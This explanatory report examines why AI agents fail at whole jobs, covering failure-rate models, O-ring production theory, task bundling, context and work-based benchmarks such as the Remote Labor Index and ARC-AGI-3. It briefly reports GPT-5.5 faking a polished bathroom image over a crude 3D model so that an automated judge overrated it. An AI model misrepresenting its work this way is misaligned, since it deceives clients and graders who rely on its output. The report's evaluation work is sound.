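When k is 1, this is the same as the half-life model. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Opus 4.5's two horizons alone would give a k of 0.48, and Ord had expected its k to be closer to the human one. Hamilton's fit to the full data put it near those of the other models, and Ord admitted he was puzzled by this.

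A curve drawn across many different tasks can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Such a fall would be encouraging, because it would suggest that an agent which gets through the opening has understood the task. But the curve can show a falling failure rate without one. Suppose a suite has two kinds of task, in equal numbers at every length, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on one kind and ten hours on the other. It fails 28 percent of the one-hour tasks. Between nine-hour and ten-hour tasks, its success rate drops by only 7 percent of its value, because by then nearly all its successes are on the easier kind. The hourly failure rate appears to have fallen from 28 percent to 7, though it never changed within any task.

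Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, when β is below 1, METR's curve could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates. Running each task twice would help to tell these cases apart. If every task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. In the imaginary suite, both chances are 56 percent for one-hour tasks. If two runs both succeed more often than one run succeeds at twice the length, the failure rate is rising within tasks.

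Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate. Results from the newer release were mixed. All these findings rest on assumptions that the records can't verify, such as that difficulty varies among short tasks in the same way as among long ones. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it.

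So the misfit rules out one fixed failure rate for all of METR's tasks, but mistakes could still be compounding within each task. It also doesn't show what the mistakes are, because misreading the brief and mistyping a number look the same on the curve.

Most employers would want a success rate far above 50 percent, and the curves give very different horizons at such rates. If a model's 50 percent horizon is one hour, its 99 percent horizon is 52 seconds under the half-life model, 36 seconds under METR's curve with β at 1, and about 3 seconds under Hamilton's with k at 0.6. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

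The explanation that errors compound also overlaps with the explanation that agents lack some trait. Ord thought the half-life pattern suggested that agents were bad at recovering from their earlier mistakes. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. They may have been better than agents at fixing their mistakes. Or the data may combine strong and weak performers, which produces the same pattern as combining easy and hard tasks. If recovery explains the difference, whether a mistake ruins the job depends on whether the agent looks for it, which takes both agency and judgement.

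### When one weak task spoils the rest

A job can also go wrong without being long. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because the launch-day cold made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this idea. Leaving out capital, it is:

> expected output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

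There are n tasks, and B is the output per worker if every task goes perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's value that remains after a worker performs one task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or that the worker always reduces its value by 5 percent.

Suppose the ten-page summary for the client's board is worth £10,000 if perfect, and producing it involves four tasks: gathering the figures, analysing them, writing the text, and working out what the board needs to know.

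| Who does the four tasks | Quality at each | Average quality | Value of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good analyst | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | £8,145 |
| A machine | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | 0.87 | £4,851 |
| The machine, with its three strong tasks made perfect | 1, 1, 1, 0.50 | 0.88 | £5,000 |
| The machine, with its weak task improved | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.98 | £9,218 |

The machine beats the analyst at three of the four tasks but produces a much less valuable summary. A benchmark that averaged the four scores would place it only slightly below her. Perfecting the three tasks it already does well is worth £149, while bringing its weak task up to her standard is worth more than £4,000.

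Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so a firm can't replace one good advertising copywriter with two mediocre ones. Nor can it replace one with fifty copies of a mediocre agent, unless somebody can reliably pick out the best of the fifty results.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have limited time, so when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Say an analyst has eight hours for four tasks and achieves a quality of 0.8 on each, which gives a product of 0.41. If a machine does two of the tasks at a quality of 0.75, and the extra time raises her quality on the other two to 0.9, the product rises to 0.46. The firm gains even though the machine is worse than the analyst at both of its tasks, and she still has a job.

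This makes lists of the tasks AI can do a poor guide to the jobs it can do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up a job's exposed tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none of them, even if the machines improve smoothly. A model could therefore improve steadily for years with little visible effect on a trade, and then change it abruptly. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. Depending on demand, she may put the time into strategy and attract more clients, or there may be less work and fewer lawyers.

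The multiplication is an assumption that suits some work better than other work. A wrong revenue figure on the first page can ruin a board paper, but one dull article in a magazine doesn't spoil the others.

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, and two co-authors classify jobs by how much it costs to separate their tasks. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026), a job is a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply give one of its tasks to a machine and leave the rest to a person. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the person without replacing her.

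Garicano gives three things that strengthen a bundle in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A routine call about a software bug may turn into a delicate conversation about the customer's account, and passing it back and forth between machine and human is expensive.
- **Spillovers between tasks.** A radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better.
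- **Shared output.** If AI drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, it is hard to say whose work caused an error, and banks and regulators want somebody to hold responsible.

Booking flights was a weak bundle. Employment among American travel agents is more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak. The agents who remain moved upmarket and charge for planning, and weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano's example of a strong bundle is accountancy. A 2013 study gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent chance of automation, but a decade later the United States still had 1.6 million of them. That fits his theory, but the explanation could also be simpler: the software of that decade couldn't interpret tax law for a particular client, however the job was divided.

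Bundling explains why a machine that can do most of a job is hard to fit into it, but not why the machine can't do the rest. If it could do every task in the bundle, nobody would have to separate them. At a customer-service firm in Hangzhou, China, that one of Garicano's co-authors visited, human agents were still indispensable for recognising what customers left unsaid and for avoiding the sort of exchange that ends up on social media. Those abilities are close to common sense and practical judgement. In that firm, bundling made the lack of them matter more, because a person had to stay on calls that the machine could mostly have handled.

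However good its judgement is, a language model can't be held responsible as a person can, because a court can't fine it or strike it off a professional register. Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can do a task alone the "autonomy threshold". In his account, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), the threshold rises as work gets messier, and some jobs require authority that AI can't hold at all.

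### What an employee picks up on the job

Splitting a job also loses information. The person who took the client's call knows things that the person writing the summary doesn't, and a machine given no context would know even less. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans concludes that AI could change how tasks are grouped into jobs just by reducing this loss of context, without automating anything.

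An Epoch AI essay uses email to illustrate the difference between doing tasks and doing a job. If AI could already do hour-long tasks in 2025, why hadn't it taken over email, when most emails take far less than an hour to write? The essay's examples are emails its author had received over the previous year. Replying to them takes more than fluent writing, which is the easy part. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the author was interested and when they were free. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what the two people had said when they last talked. To advise someone who wanted to do similar research, it would need to know what working at Epoch AI is like.

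Some of this is simple to fix, for instance by giving the AI access to a calendar. Recording everyone's conversations in the corridor is technically possible too, but few offices would accept it. One of the emails doesn't fit the pattern, because it asked for feedback on a piece of work and the obstacle was the AI's lack of expertise in the topic.

Context matters to people in much the same way. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists. Even with their training and all the usual human traits, the radiologists performed worse on average when they lacked contextual information about the case. AI predictions did not improve their average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and misjudged how much the predictions overlapped with what they already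 knew.

An employee picks up most of her context by working, rather than from a briefing. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He wrote that language models couldn't do this, so users were stuck with whatever abilities a model had on the first day. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. It wouldn't work to send her away after her first mistake and give written notes on what went wrong to another child who had never touched a saxophone.

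Zvi replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he was less sceptical on many of these points, and developers have since released memory features that deal with part of the problem. The software typically saves notes from earlier sessions and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads next time. This works well for facts. One line in a file is enough to record that the client's board always meets on the last Thursday of the quarter. It works less well for skills, because the analyst may not be able to say what made her fourth summary better than her third. The features have narrowed the gap Patel described but not closed it, since Fable 5.2 was still struggling with memory in its simulated vending business in late 2026.

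This gap is a problem for the claim that models are already generally intelligent and lack only agency, initiative and common sense. If general intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across many unlike problems, a system that can't learn from its own work is missing some of it. Hendrycks and colleagues take this view, and give ten of the hundred points in their scoring to storing new memories.

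An agent may also lack context simply because it didn't look for it. The analyst knows her client's habits because she asked, sat in on meetings and read old correspondence that nobody had told her to read. When METR's researchers read through failed runs by early agents, they noticed that the agents had trouble when they had to "proactively seek out relevant information". An agent that doesn't know the deadline, but could have emailed the client to ask, lacks judgement as well as context.

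### Telling the explanations apart

A low success rate on whole jobs fits all of these explanations, so researchers have to test them by changing one thing at a time. Zhao proposes the first two experiments below, and the others follow from the arguments above.

| Experiment | Result if no trait is missing | Result if agency or judgement is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run one task at several lengths, many times each | Success falls with length, and the mistakes differ from run to run | Runs keep failing at the same point, where the brief leaves a choice open |
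| Plant a mistake early in the job | The agent repairs it on meeting the evidence | The agent meets the evidence and builds on the mistake anyway |
| Test the parts separately, then the whole job | Success on the whole is close to the product of the separate rates | Success on the whole is far below the product |
| State a needed fact in the brief, or leave it in a folder the agent can open | The agent does about equally well both ways | The agent does well only when the brief states the fact |
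| Give the agent a full written handover from the last person in the post | The agent does about as well as that person | The agent has the facts but still misses what matters |

In the third experiment, if an agent completes each of four parts 90 percent of the time, multiplying those rates gives an expected success rate of about 66 percent for the whole job. If it manages only 30 percent, something goes wrong when it has to join the parts up, such as choosing the order or noticing that an early result has changed what the later parts require. This suggests weak agency, but the agent may also have lost track of an early result in a very long transcript, so a careful tester would repeat the job with the earlier results pinned where the agent can see them. An agent can also do better than expected. If its failures all fall on the same difficult clients, it will complete more than 66 percent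 of the whole jobs.

One result counts against compounding as the whole explanation. AI agents have not done worse on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones, though they should have if only the number of steps mattered.

All five experiments start by assigning the agent a job, so, like the benchmarks, they can't detect a lack of initiative.

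## How AI systems score on tests built from paid work

Nobody has yet put dozens of models into ordinary jobs and compared their performance with their test scores. The closest substitute is a benchmark whose tasks come from paid work, and scores on these benchmarks vary widely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them in February, when the best scores were 74 percent on GDPval, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between those two scores comes from differences between the tests.

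OpenAI built GDPval around 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026) covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, while Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 fields of computer-based work. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) wanted the requests in *DAYJOB*, the newest of these tests, to be as short as the ones colleagues send each other.

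| Test | Tasks | Where the tasks came from | What the agent gets | Average time for a person | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | Experts devised them | Long instructions, usually with one file or none | 7 hours | Experts, who compare the work blind with a professional's |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | Bankers, consultants and lawyers devised them | Clear instructions and a cluttered file system | 2 hours | An AI model with an expert's checklist |
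| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 | Experts, mostly from projects they had finished | A full specification, files and professional software | Hours to weeks | Mostly computer scripts |
| DAYJOB | 130 | Healthcare and finance professionals devised them | A short request and 20 or so files | 14 to 17 hours | An AI model with an expert's checklist |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Freelancers sold copies of past projects | The client's brief and the files it needs | 29 hours | People, who compare the work with the freelancer's |

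### Where the tasks come from

Clients had paid for most projects in the Remote Labor Index before any researcher saw them. An expert who invents a task instead may leave out the awkward details that make real work hard. Brand and Burnham also note that Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, used language models to make its tasks harder. The 30 percent score therefore comes from tasks made harder for models, and bankers' ordinary work may be easier.

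Sun and colleagues collected many finished projects but kept only those whose results a program could check. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject. They would accept an instruction to rebuild a particular existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. But an agent rebuilding a game doesn't have to decide what would make a good one, which is largely what studios pay designers to do.

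No benchmark covers much of the economy. Sun and colleagues sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into their 55 fields and found that 13 fields had no test. Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after matching 43 benchmarks to American occupations. Developers test agents heavily on programming, but most jobs and pay are in other kinds of work.

### How much the agent is told

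DAYJOB's requests are shorter than GDPval's instructions, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 for GDPval, and the files supplied with them include irrelevant and outdated ones. One healthcare request is only for a short document about a case for "the upcoming M&M". Hospital staff would know that this is a morbidity and mortality meeting, where doctors review cases that went badly. The agent has to work out from the files what the meeting needs.

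Finley and colleagues mention an OpenAI finding that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions omitted where to find the data and how to approach the problem. This is better evidence about the effect of context than DAYJOB's low scores, because OpenAI changed only the instructions, whereas DAYJOB also differs from GDPval in its fields, files and marking.

One DAYJOB task involves an error similar to the swapped digits in the analyst's brief. A firm is about to send a new client its first fund reports, and somebody asks whether anything in the 13-file pack should delay them. A screenshot in one file shows a share price in South African cents. A colleague has entered the number as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, totalling $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It missed the $25.7 million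 error and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

That failure could be due to ignorance, since the only sign of cents on the screen is a small "r" in the currency code. In another task, the same model had the relevant knowledge but misjudged what to do with it. A clinician at an urgent-care centre asks the model to check the blood tests before she discharges a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a form of facial paralysis that usually passes. The chart also records neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. The model noted that facial weakness with neck pain might have that cause, then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and judged it reasonable to send the patient home. A Grok model with the same chart recommended keeping the patient for emergency scans.

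### Who decides whether the work is good enough

GDPval's graders compare a professional's work with a model's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. This stops them from marking work down just because a machine did it. Brand and Burnham worry instead that outsiders don't know whether the graders judge the work as paying customers would or respond to polished presentation.

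Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for the Remote Labor Index and found that an agent's work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, especially in design. They instead asked people to judge the work as a whole, as a reasonable client would. The evaluators seem to know which version is the agent's, so the grading could be harsher than GDPval's.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to see whether it could replace human graders. The agent opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center tuned the agent on four earlier models until it passed about 3 percent of their work, as human graders had, then tried it on two new models.

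| Model | Pass rate from human graders | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge scored the new models two to three times too high, though it still ranked models in nearly the right order. One project shows how a judge can overrate a model. The task was to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

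APEX-Agents and DAYJOB both depend on AI judges. Their task is easier than deciding whether a client would be happy, because an expert has already listed what to check. DAYJOB's judge goes through the list item by item, opening the file, recalculating the numbers and giving its evidence. It may well be more accurate than the judge the Center tried, but Finley and colleagues give no figures for how often it agrees with human experts. The judge is also a Claude model, as is the top model in DAYJOB's table.

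Scripts are the cheapest way to grade work, and programmers have used them the longest. In August 2025 METR compared them with human reviewers by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready to add to the project without further work. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers, the programmers who decide what code a project accepts, to review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents that wrote this code dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise it after a first review, which human contributors normally get.

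So cheap graders tend to score AI systems too high. The rule for combining marks can matter just as much. A DAYJOB attempt passes only if it meets every item on a list that typically has about 50. An agent that met each of 50 items 97 percent of the time, independently, would pass 22 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 24.7 percent of healthcare attempts under that rule, and 62.4 percent if meeting nine-tenths of the items is enough. Neither figure is obviously right. A board paper shouldn't fail because of a missing footnote, but all the items count equally, so an attempt that leaves out one decisive warning could also pass under the looser rule.

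### The Remote Labor Index, from 2.5 to 41.3 percent

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41. The 358 freelancers they recruited averaged more than 2,300 hours of work each on the site. They supplied 550 projects, and the researchers discarded any that were incomplete or impossible to grade fairly. Another 33 projects came from work the team found elsewhere online. The final 240 include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements, logos and reports.

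Half the projects took a professional 11.5 hours or less, but some took more than a hundred. The median price was $200, and the projects cost $143,991 in total.

Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4 percent agreement between the three evaluators. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two evaluators who each rejected 97.5 percent of the work at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. Agreement will be more informative now that a substantial share of the work passes.

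| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

At the benchmark's launch in October 2025, Manus completed an even smaller share of the projects by value than by number. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* puts its earnings at $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total, so the projects it passed were mostly cheaper ones. Nearly half of all failed attempts were not of professional quality. More than a third were incomplete, with videos that stopped early or empty folders, and others contained corrupt files or inconsistent drawings. One project was to change the diamond in a photographed ring. The agent ignored the photograph and submitted pictures of two new rings, which didn't match.

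Fable 5's result in July first appeared as 16.1 percent. That figure covered only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had judged by then, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If the remaining 22 had all failed, the rate would have been 14.6 percent.

The November figure comes second-hand from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the top of the leaderboard as of 10 November. Fable 5.2 leads, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8, Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 17.1. All five figures match whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes them slightly more credible, and Zvi also reported a large gain for Fable 5.2. The article doesn't name the graders. The Center for AI Safety wrote in July that Scale Labs, part of the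 data company Scale AI, runs the manual evaluations, so its staff probably judged these attempts too.

Chance can't explain the rise, because with 240 projects the margin of error on 41.3 percent is about six points either way. Leaked answers couldn't explain much of it either. The researchers have published only ten of the projects, and even if Fable 5.2 had passed all ten because it saw them in training, it would still have passed 89 of the other 230, or 39 percent.

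The Center for AI Safety has said that the score doubles every three months, and the start and end points fit that pace. But the last doubling depends on one model, Fable 5.2, without which the record would have risen only from 15.8 to 21.3 percent since July. Welingelichte Kringen also points out that a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

Some of the earlier rise came from giving the agents more time and resources. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a larger budget and a second agent to criticise their drafts. More time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent with a much longer time limit and a better-equipped computer than the first agents had. In July, Fable 5 passed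 nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but mainly because it costs more to run.

The Center also checked whether success falls as tasks get longer, as METR found in software. It grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, and each model's pass rate was flat or rose slightly with length. Transcribing music is quick for a professional, but the agents couldn't do it, whereas they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length may have mattered so little because a project can take a long time due to fiddly detail as much as the number of decisions. One freelancer spent 60 hours on animations of a pair of earbuds, and presumably a lot of that time went into adjusting and rendering.

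### Scores on the other tests

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74 percent on GDPval in February. Graders preferred its work to the professional's in 60 percent of comparisons and called a tie in another 14 percent. By summer, several models were scoring around 85 percent on the public tasks, according to Mercor, which had also written new tasks in the same style.

| Model | GDPval's public tasks | Mercor's new tasks |
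|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last of these five models to first on the new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone should have left the models in roughly the same order. Some of the others are probably better at GDPval than at the work it represents, either because their training data included the public tasks or because their developers concentrated on that style of task. The choice of grader may matter too. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by over 100 rating points on a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means winning about 64 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

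The 30 percent on APEX-Agents is the share of tasks on which Opus 4.6 met every item on the checklist. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the leaderboard now ranks models by the average share of items they meet, which is a more lenient measure. A higher score there may therefore reflect the different measure rather than progress since February.

DAYJOB scores also depend on how strictly attempts are graded. In the September results, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 24.7 percent in healthcare and 23.9 percent in finance, while the median model scored 0.6 and 2.5 percent. By mid-November, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page listed Opus 5.5 at 48.3 and 42.5 percent. Finley and colleagues calculated that counting attempts that meet 95 percent of the items would multiply the top five scores by an average of 2.7 in healthcare and 1.8 in finance. The newer scores for those models are higher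 by the same factors, so the page almost certainly uses this looser rule, and the increase doesn't mean that the model's ability doubled in two months.

The hardest of the three levels in Agents' Last Exam has 38 public tasks. At the launch in June 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* gave an average pass rate of 2.6 percent on that level, as did an early abstract of the paper of the same name by Sun and colleagues. A revised version of the paper, which compares more agents, gives an average under 1 percent. Most agents passed none of the 38 tasks, and the best passed one.

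Overall scores have risen quickly. In June, the best agent passed 26 percent of all the public tasks. Opus 5.5 later reached 38.2 percent on a leaderboard that Snorkel AI has since archived. By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, passing 45.9 percent of a revised set of 122 tasks. A few points of that rise come from the revision, since Opus 5.5 went from 38.2 percent on the old tasks to 43.4 percent on the new set. The new leaderboard doesn't separate the three levels. The hardest tasks made up about a quarter of the original public set, so a model could pass 46 percent overall and still fail nearly all of them.

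Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. In about three-quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose a poor approach, and they attribute this mainly to missing specialist knowledge. When the agent didn't know how an engineer would use the proper design software, it tended to write a makeshift script instead. A well-educated adult with no training in the trade would probably do something similar, so these failures are weak evidence that the agent lacked a trait people normally have.

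### How much of the gap has closed

When the Remote Labor Index launched, Scale AI argued that the agents' 97.5 percent failure rate didn't support fears of imminent, widespread automation. It concluded that agents were good at creating things from a simple prompt but couldn't act as reliable, detail-minded professionals. The evidence supports that conclusion about the agents of the time, which sometimes handed in empty folders even though they could already answer hard exam questions.

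The same evidence was a poor guide to later scores. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham thought it reasonable to expect the Remote Labor Index to take the longest of their three benchmarks to reach its ceiling. By November the best score was ten times higher. Anyone who took the 2.5 percent as a sign that models lacked something more training couldn't supply now has to explain the 99 accepted projects. If what's missing matters only for the other 141, someone should be able to identify those projects in advance.

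It is also unclear how far 41.3 percent is from human performance, because nobody has published the score a second, equally good freelancer would get. That freelancer would not score 100 percent, because the evaluators would sometimes prefer the original work. She would presumably match or beat it at least half the time, and perhaps far more often, since most competent work would satisfy a reasonable client. Fable 5.2 would be most of the way to a human score of 60 percent, but less than halfway to one of 95 percent. The 74 percent on GDPval is harder to interpret for the same reason. It is well above the 50 percent an equally good professional would get if there were no ties, but it comes from tasks with much fuller instructions.

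A client who hires an agent also has to check its work. The projects cost $633 on average. If Fable 5 was as likely to pass an expensive project as a cheap one, an attempt in July, when its pass rate was 15.8 percent, was worth about $100, and the evaluators had allowed it to spend up to $150. At a pass rate of 41.3 percent, an attempt is worth about $261. That probably leaves a profit, but three in five attempts still fail, and somebody has to pay for checking which ones, because an automated judge that passes two or three times as much work as it should isn't good enough.

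It is harder to tell which abilities improved. Truncated videos and empty folders suggest that an agent didn't check its work or persist, while an ugly logo suggests that it draws badly. Scale AI's breakdown of failures covers the agents of 2025. A similar breakdown of Fable 5.2's 141 failures would show whether agents have become more careful or mostly better at making pictures. Fable 5 still had lapses that a careful jeweller would avoid. The Center for AI Safety called its ring design much better than those of earlier models but still unprofessional, because the model had rounded off the prongs in a low-effort way.

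### Work that the tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring. It also excludes search-engine optimisation, or getting a website to appear higher in search results, because the effects take too long to appear. A score of 41 percent on the index therefore doesn't mean that a system can do 41 percent of remote work.

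The other tests also have no clients. Brand and Burnham note that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. DAYJOB's short requests have some of the vagueness of real work, but its standard instructions tell the agent to do its best without asking for clarification. The analyst who emails her client about a missing deadline is using practical judgement, but an agent would not score higher on any of these tests for doing the same.

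Most of the tasks would take a person between a few hours and a few weeks. None runs for months while the client changes its requirements, a supplier goes bankrupt and a colleague leaves. The tasks also lack the context of a real business, such as its policies, strategy and past mistakes. Tests inside a real organisation, which Epoch AI has tried with its own staff's tasks, include some of this context. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with perfect scores would change professional jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

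In all five tests, somebody has already decided that the task is worth doing. A newer set of DAYJOB tasks, on tax, leaves a little more of that decision to the agent. The agent has to search a client's records for issues the client may have overlooked, much as the analyst did when she looked at last quarter's report. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8 percent of attempts, even under the looser rule. But the model is told from the start that it has a tax assignment, whereas nobody had asked the analyst to look at the old report.

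## Whether AI systems show agency and initiative

A high score on assigned work can be evidence of agency but is very weak evidence of initiative. Other tests and trials leave more decisions to the agent, which may have to discover how a game is won, choose what a shop will sell, or think of a business to start.

### Working out how to win

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for most people and hard for machines. Its third benchmark, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to finish a level. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, working out how a game behaves, setting a goal,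 and planning a way to reach it.

The models do get one instruction, though: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers have already chosen the goal, and the model has to discover it. This resembles the analyst working out from a vague email what the client's board needs. It is less like her check of last quarter's report, because a model that pursued something more interesting than winning would score nothing.

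Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. That is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100 percent of them, so an individual person could still fail at some. For each level that a model completes, its score is:

> level score = (moves a typical successful person needed / moves the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that completed only the easy first level of every game, at human speed, would score 6.7 percent overall. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In most games it must have either failed to finish even the first level or needed far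 more moves than a person.

A few months earlier, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had found that a program could beat the leading language models on early versions of the games through organised trial and error, keeping track of the states it had reached.

AI systems improved quickly. By the summer, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 7.8 percent, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same conditions in September, and 99.9 percent under different conditions.

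### Why one model got two scores

The conditions differ in what the model can remember. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness ("harness" is another word for a scaffold), a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before it moves:

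| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the better memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. There can't be much hidden reasoning to preserve at "none", so the improvement probably came from keeping the record of earlier moves.

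Using the Standard harness is a bit like playing a board game while forgetting everything after each turn except what you wrote on a notepad. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no notepad, but they could remember their moves. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the Standard harness too.

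OpenAI had found a similar result with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model finished all six levels of one game with these memory features, whereas no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. Some of the apparent inability to discover goals was therefore a failure to retain information.

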